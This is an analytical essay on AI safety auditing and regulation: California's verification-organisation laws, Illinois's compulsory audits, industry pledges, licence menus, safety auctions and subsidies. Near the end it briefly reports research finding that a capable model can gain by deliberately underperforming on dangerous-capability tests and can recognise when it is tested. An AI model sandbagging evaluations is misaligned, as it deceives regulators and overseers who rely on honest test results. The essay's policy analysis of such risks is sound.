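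The auditor gives its report to the audited firm and must keep the records for ten years. The law doesn't require the auditor to send the report to the state or publish it. The report must describe each fault, possible remedies where appropriate, and any gaps in the auditor's access. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through a state website, and auditors can't punish employees who do so. If the agency in charge finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

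SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of bribery but doesn't protect the $250,000 in the earlier example, because the developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire a more lenient auditor next year. A market rate may also be too low to fund the work, as in Gujarat, where it was well below the cost of a proper audit.

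California's system therefore resembles the one the Gujarat experiment replaced. In both, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, the state certifies auditors, and a dishonest auditor risks losing its registration. California also bans fees that depend on the result and protects whistleblowers at audit firms, but it doesn't provide for assigned auditors, payment from a common pool or routine repeat tests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told reporters that industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", but her law still lets companies choose their auditors.

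Companies may also influence the standards. Bodies applying to become verification organisations propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency assesses these against its published criteria. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write both minimum and advanced standards.

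### What an audit is worth in court

The legal benefit of an audit is small. If somebody sues over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The company gets no immunity, and a judge or jury decides how much weight the audit deserves.

The provision also doesn't say that an audit must count in the company's favour. It refers only to whether an audit was performed, so a report of a fault that the developer then ignored could help the victim. Mondaq describes the meaning as unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts could probably have considered a relevant audit without the provision, in which case it adds little.

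Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered certified developers much more legal protection. The first AI version made certification an affirmative defence, which could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage. A later draft created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim would have had to disprove. The legislature dropped both provisions.

A large legal reward for certification makes more developers seek audits, but it also makes a dishonest audit more valuable. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million in damages. If certification cut that by 90%, it would be worth $9 million, and the developer would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. If it cut that by 1%, it would be worth only $100,000, and the developer might not bother with an audit that costs $200,000. The drafts offered a large reward without doing much to fix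 the certifier's own incentives, so the legislature had good reason to remove it, but developers now have only a weak incentive to take part.

### Compulsory audits, promises and a federal draft

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both laws. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to work with national experts and recommend whether California should go further. The options include stationing verification organisations inside the leading developers, having them verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and adding a government-verified "kill switch" to advanced models. The experts also had to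 consider wider incident reporting.

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed in July, requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Compulsory audits reach careless developers that wouldn't volunteer for them. They also guarantee business for auditors, including lenient ones, and Gujarat's old system was compulsory too. The independence requirement will protect the public only if developers can't punish auditors for bad reports.

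Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September, but it isn't legally enforceable. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The board committee could reduce the auditor's conflict of interest a little if it, rather than the managers, hired the auditor, as US law requires for the financial audits of listed companies. But directors also answer to shareholders, who gain from an early release.

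Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

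An evaluator embedded in the company could see skipped tests, training problems and staff objections that an outsider with only the finished model would miss. But embedding may make independence harder. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own study, though, the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. The US nuclear regulator also keeps inspectors permanently at power plants, but it employs them itself and moves them on after several years. An embedded evaluator whom the developer pays and can remove would have similar access without those safeguards.

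Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each of the largest developers and its models, and would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. This is an improvement on a report that goes only to the client, because the developer couldn't keep the worst findings to itself. But an evaluator that didn't look hard would have nothing to report. Registration won't change that if developers can choose and pay their evaluators, and Baker Botts' summary doesn't cover whether they can.

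Even with an accurate report, the government could block a model under the bill only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would also need to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The Gujarat results suggest that developers close to this threshold would respond most to honest audits, while those with lesser faults would have little reason to change. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. Anthropic would be subject to the rules it has drafted, so lawmakers have reason to examine these limits closely.

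| Measure | Must developers be audited? | Main protection against a lenient auditor | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Registration, independence rules and a ban on fees tied to results | The firm chooses and pays, and no one routinely repeats the tests |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | No, but experts must consider a larger role for verifiers | Earlier criteria for verification organisations | Stronger measures are only recommendations |
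| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | A requirement of independence | A compulsory audit can still be a lenient one |
| White House accord | Only by promise | A board committee and a federal overseer | Nobody can enforce it in court |
| Embedded evaluators | Only by promise | Close access to the company's work | The host can withdraw its invitation |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, the largest developers | Registration and a duty to report imminent dangers | The government could act only on extreme risks |

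As described, none of these measures includes random assignment of auditors, payment from a common pool or routine repeat tests, the reforms that Gujarat combined. None appears to make auditors liable to victims either, although California can refer a dishonest auditor to its attorney general.

California may be able to add repeat tests without a new law. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further standards of independence and regulations reasonably necessary to carry it out. Assigning auditors and pooling their fees would probably need legislation, because SB 813 expressly lets a company pay its own verifier. Developers are more likely to object to a second outside team examining an unreleased model, especially a team they didn't choose, than to the cost. If five developers each needed a $2 million audit and a second team repeated a fifth of the work, the audits would cost $12 million a year,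 or $2.4 million per developer. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions.

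## Licences, auctions and subsidies that reward safer models

Even an honest auditor learns about a model from a limited number of tests. The developer has watched the model for months and usually has a better idea of how it will behave. A regulator can use that knowledge by offering terms that are profitable only for developers who expect their models to do well. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when such terms exist.

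### Making a developer bet on its own model

In one proposed scheme, a developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence limits how much the developer may charge, based on how the model performs in the regulator's tests. At least one licence should earn the developer more than the fee on average if the model meets the rule. If it doesn't, no licence should return more than the fee on average, so the developer stays away. The regulator doesn't need to see the model's weights or training data, and the money comes from the developer's customers.

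Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule requires a model to handle more than 75% of test questions safely. The developer pays $100,000, which becomes the starting value of its licence. Each safe answer raises the value by 10%, and each unsafe answer cuts it by 30%. At 75%, gains and losses both average 7.5% per question, so the developer breaks even. If the model is safe 90% of the time, the licence gains an average of 6% per question, and if it is safe 60% of the time, the licence loses 6%. After 50 questions, the expected values of these two licences are about $1.8 million and $4,500. A more confident developer can choose a licence with steps of 20% and 60%, which also breaks even at 75%.

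A licence can also depend on a single pass-or-fail test, but then the fee has to rise with the size of the market. Suppose the test costs $500,000 to enter and wrongly passes 3% of unsafe models. If passing gives access to a market worth $10 million, the developer of an unsafe model can expect to gain $300,000, less than the fee, and stays out. If the market is worth $100 million, the expected gain is $3 million, so the developer enters, and 3% of such models reach the public. Developers will enter unsafe models whenever the false-pass rate multiplied by the market's value exceeds the fee.

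A test that is too strict can also deter developers of compliant models. When Singh and colleagues simulated a fee worth 15% of the market, these developers stayed away if fewer than 15% of compliant models would pass. The regulator therefore needs a reasonable estimate of what each market is worth.

The scheme assumes that developers know how their models perform and care only about average profit. A small firm might refuse a bet that is good on average but could ruin it, and an overconfident firm might accept a bad one.

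### Why a checklist can fail

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can admit every compliant model and deter every failing one exactly when models on the threshold count as failing and so does any random mixture of failing models. A rule that requires an average score above 75% meets both conditions, because mixing models that score 75% or less can't produce a score above 75%, but a rule with several requirements often doesn't meet the second.

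Suppose the rule requires a score above 75% on each of two tasks, answering refund questions and refusing to help fraudsters. Model A scores 95% on refunds and 60% on fraud, and Model B scores 60% on refunds and 95% on fraud, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to A or B at random scores 77.5% on both tasks and passes without improving either model.

The licences can't correct this, because a mixture's expected payout is the average of its parts' expected payouts. Suppose a licence costs $100 and pays according to one test question. If the mixture's expected payout is $110, the expected payouts of A and B must average $110, so at least one failing model would also make a profit. If the regulator sets the payouts so that neither A's nor B's expected payout exceeds $100, the mixture's can't either. The same limit applies to a single model that scores 77.5% on both tasks, because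 its results look the same as the mixture's.

A longer test weakens this argument if the developer chooses between A and B separately for each request. Over hundreds of questions, the mixture scores about 77.5% on both tasks while A and B each do badly on one, so the regulator could reward only services that do well on both. The averaging argument still holds for a developer that picks one model at random for the whole test. The regulator also has to decide whether it wants the mixture. For refunds, the mixture is as accurate as a single model with the same score, but for fraud it may be worse, because a fraudster whom B refuses can ask again until A answers.

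In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tested a mixture of this kind. Three forbidden services each produced three types of result in slightly uneven proportions, such as 35%, 35% and 30%. A provider that mixed the three services equally produced each type a third of the time. A regulator that compared the provider with each forbidden service separately gave it a licence, but one that also forbade mixtures did not.

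A regulator that forbids every mixture of failing models must also reject some good models. In the two-task example, a model that scores 100% and 75% fails, as does one that scores 75% and 100%, and an even mixture of the two scores 87.5% on both. The regulator would therefore have to reject every model whose average is 87.5% or lower, including one that scores 85% on each task. Adding tasks forces the regulator to reject more good models. With ten tasks, a model would need an average above 97.5%.

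The regulator could instead set a threshold for a weighted average of the tasks, which satisfies the theorem. But a threshold of 75% for a simple average would admit Model A, which helps fraudsters 40% of the time. The theorem causes the same difficulty for rules about the worst-served group of users, which people may want because averages hide bad treatment of a minority. Where the tasks are separate products, such as legal and medical advice, the regulator could avoid the problem by licensing each one separately.

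### Bird photographs and fairness gaps

Singh and colleagues also tested their licences on real image classifiers trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by relying on the background. The regulator wanted to exclude classifiers that did this. After 300 images, the licence of a classifier trained to do well on its worst group of photographs had grown to the maximum of 250, compared with a fee of 15. A classifier trained in the ordinary way never recovered its fee. The difference came mostly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

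The regulator here defined forbidden behaviour using the ordinary classifier mixed with random guessing, so it knew exactly what to look for. It would not have this advantage in practice.

Another simulation tested a fairness rule that required a model's rates of positive results for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points. The licence used a rough estimate of this gap that erred on the side of exclusion, so compliant providers started to take part only when their gap was down to about 45 points. A provider with a gap of 50 might stay out despite complying. None of the three experiments involved a language model or a company deciding whether to enter a market.

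### A prize for the safer of two models

A licence that only separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones gives developers little reason to go far beyond the minimum standard. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a competition that would give them a reason, assuming a regulator can bar any model below a minimum safety level.

If a regulator only sets a minimum safety level, each developer spends just enough to reach it, and developers that would earn less than that amount from releasing a model don't submit one. Bornstein and colleagues add a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The regulator randomly pairs the models that pass and gives the prize to the safer model in each pair, so about half the entrants win. The researchers call this an all-pay auction because each developer's bid is what it spends on safety,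 and the losers can't get their money back.

A developer that values the prize at *v* does best by spending:

*b* = *p* + *v*·*F*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*

Here *p* is the cost of reaching the minimum, and *F*(*v*) is the share of entrants who value the prize at less than *v*. If the minimum costs $20 million to reach and the entrants' values are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, the formula becomes 20 + *v*²/20, in millions of dollars.

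| Value of the prize to the developer | Spending beyond the minimum | Chance of winning | Average profit from competing for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $0.8 million | 40% | $0.8 million |
| $8 million | $3.2 million | 80% | $3.2 million |
| $10 million | $5 million | 100% | $5 million |

No developer can do better by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. To raise its chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the developer in the middle row would have to spend another $850,000 for an average gain of $800,000. If it cut its chance to 70%, it would save $750,000 but lose $800,000 on average. The prize also attracts developers that would otherwise stay out. Without the prize, a developer that could earn only $18 million from releasing its model would not pay $20 million to reach the minimum. If it values the prize at $8 million, it comes out $1.2 million ahead on average.

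In Bornstein and colleagues' simulations, about 15% more developers took part than with a plain minimum, and developers spent about 20% more on compliance. The paper's summary describes the 20% figure as a rise in compliance, but the simulations measured spending. The gain in participation vanished when meeting the minimum cost very little, because everyone entered anyway, or cost a great deal, because nobody did. The figures depend on assumed values for releasing a model and winning the prize, so they illustrate the formula and don't predict how companies would behave.

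In equilibrium, a developer spends according to how much it wants the prize, not how much harm its model could do. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training may hardly notice an $8 million tax credit. Faster approval would be worth more and would cost taxpayers nothing, but it would give the regulator less time to check the model. With only a handful of developers, rivals could also agree to spend the minimum and take turns winning.

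Random pairing is unfair if the two safest models meet. Bornstein and colleagues suggest pairing the models many times and sharing out the prize by the number of wins, or paying each developer according to its rank. The prize could also go to fewer winners. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) finds that concentrating prize money on the top places reduces manipulation in labour-market contests where entrants can manipulate the measure that decides the prizes. It is unknown whether this holds for a few AI companies. No later work seems to have built on the auction or tried it with real developers.

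### Can one score stand for safety?

The auction needs a single number to compare two models. Bornstein and colleagues argue that a regulator can weight several measures and add them up, and point to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which averages experts' judgements on matters such as resistance to attack and planning for extreme risks. They also assume that spending more always raises the score. To test this, they trained image classifiers on faces and raised the share of photographs from a minority group from 5% to 50%. A measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38, which supports the assumption for one kind of data and one kind of unfairness.

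When a prize depends on a combined score, developers will improve whatever part of the score is cheapest. Suppose the score gives equal weight to refund accuracy and resistance to fraud, and that a point of accuracy costs $100,000 while a point of fraud resistance costs $400,000. An extra $800,000 buys eight points of accuracy or two of fraud resistance, so the developer spends it on accuracy. The prize then adds nothing to protection against fraud, even if fraud does more harm than refund errors. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this problem in 1991 for jobs with several parts, where strong rewards for some parts draw effort away from the rest.

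The regulator could give fraud resistance more than four times the weight of accuracy, but it would have to know the costs, which only developers know well. It could also set a separate minimum for each task and award the prize on the total. The regulator in the auction can bar models directly, so it doesn't rely on failing developers choosing to stay away. Separate minimums still don't determine how to rank a model that leaks personal data against one that helps a fraudster, and an average score would rank them without anyone debating the choice.

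### Paying for safety instead of requiring it

Legislators who won't pass strict rules may still agree to pay for safety. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes rewards that he thinks could pass in a United States reluctant to restrict its AI companies. He also argues that nobody yet knows enough about making models safe to write good rules, so paying for research should come first.

| Reward | What earns it | Who pays | How a firm could game it |
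|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Spending on safety research | Taxpayers | Relabel ordinary development as safety work |
| Tax credit for buyers | Buying a certified AI service | Taxpayers | Find a lenient certifier, or change the model after certification |
| Public purchasing | Evidence of leadership in safety | The agencies that buy, if they accept a dearer or weaker product | Supply a safer version to the government than to everyone else |
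| Cash prize or promise to buy | A working solution to a named problem | Taxpayers, if somebody succeeds | Build something that works only in the judges' tests |
| Patent with compulsory licensing | Inventing a safety technique | Rivals, through royalties | Patent minor or obvious techniques |
| Medal or public ranking | Recognised safety research | Almost nobody | Train for the ranking and neglect what it leaves out |

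The research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. Arbel argues that the companies already had money and that the credit changed what they spent it on. His example from AI is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of its computing power and, he says, later gave it 1% to 2%.

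In the earlier catastrophe example, a developer with assets of $800 billion spent about $1.8 billion on safety, although $6.1 billion would have been best for society. A tax credit for 20% of the cost would raise its spending to about $2.2 billion. The credit would cost taxpayers about $430 million, mostly for work the developer would have done anyway, but it would be worth paying because it would cut the expected harm by about $1.9 billion. Raising spending to $6.1 billion would take a credit for 84% of the cost. Tsoy likewise finds that subsidies can raise both safety investment and profits but need public money.

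The main danger is that developers will relabel other work as safety research to claim the subsidy. Arbel acknowledges that scores on safety tests tend to rise as models become more capable, so ordinary progress can pass for safety work. He replies that developers already invest heavily in capabilities and would have no reason to scheme for a little more. This answers the fear that they would divert the subsidy into capability research, but they could also keep the money. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on safety research and $200 million on reliability work that it would do for its customers anyway. A 20% credit pays $10 million for the research, and relabelling the reliability work brings in another $40 million without making anything safer.

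Governments can limit this by paying only for spending above a firm's past level, as the ordinary US research credit roughly does, and by auditing claims. *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, also proposes taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work. Developers would then still have something to lose after collecting the credit, but the tax authority would need a definition of "unsafe" that holds up in court.

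A buyers' credit could supply an incentive that the market lacks by paying the travel agency to choose a model that protects outsiders. If the agency buys a billion tokens a month at $10 per million, a 10% credit saves it $1,000. The developer of a certified model could then raise its price to $10.50, in which case the agency would still save $550 and the developer would collect an extra $500. Arbel expects the credit to influence foreign developers too, as American energy-efficiency standards influenced foreign appliance makers. However, the credit works only if certification reliably identifies safer models, and buyers can't easily tell whether the model they receive is the one that was certified.

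Rewarding safer models through public purchasing requires no new tax break but gives officials a lot of discretion. Arbel would offer leading firms priority for federal contracts, quicker security clearances, access to government data and lighter compliance procedures. Lighter compliance would reduce scrutiny of firms that had done well so far, even though their next models might be less safe. He cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War to show how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. An agency that wanted a model with fewer refusals could use the same purchasing power to weaken safety.

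Governments can also promise to pay for a result that nobody has achieved yet. Arbel cites the precedent of Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its money and purchasing power to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. A government could similarly promise to pay for a tool that identifies the model behind a fraudulent message, but only if somebody builds one.

Arbel's patent proposal addresses techniques that rivals can copy. The inventor would have to license them to everyone at modest, non-discriminatory rates. The patent would give developers a reason to publish, but even a small royalty could slow the spread of a technique that the public would want every developer to adopt immediately. By contrast, Volvo, his opening example, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt freely.

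The medal would go to perhaps three organisations a year, if they publish some of their safety methods. Arbel compares it to the Baldrige award for quality, which carries no cash but which one government-commissioned analysis credited with benefits 820 times its costs. He also cites a US workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Members had to meet the programme's standards to join, so the gap may partly reflect how safe they already were.

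Arbel claims that companies can't reliably fake prestige. The claim is more convincing for a medal that experts award after studying published work than for a public ranking, which is a test score like any other.

### How developers can inflate a safety score

Any reward based on a score encourages developers to raise the score in the easiest way, whether or not the model becomes safer. One way is to retake the test until the model passes. A model that is safe 74% of the time has roughly a 30% chance of scoring above 75% on 400 questions, and a better than 80% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. Charging an entry fee for each attempt helps prevent this. If the licence is designed so that developers break even on average when their model is safe 75% of the time, the developer of this model loses money on average with every attempt.

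A fee doesn't help when the test itself is misleading. Developers can train on questions that resemble the test, a kind of overfitting that Singh and colleagues say their theory leaves out. Models can also recognise tests. According to *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), a more capable system gains by underperforming when a low score on dangerous abilities leads to wider access. The incentive to distort the result may therefore lie with the model as well as the developer.

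Regulators can make this harder by writing new questions for each test, keeping them secret and drawing some from real customers' requests. Singh and colleagues' licences can also change in value as evidence accumulates, so a regulator could keep adjusting them after release. A developer can't prepare its model for conversations that haven't happened yet, but customers would have to accept that a regulator might read their conversations.
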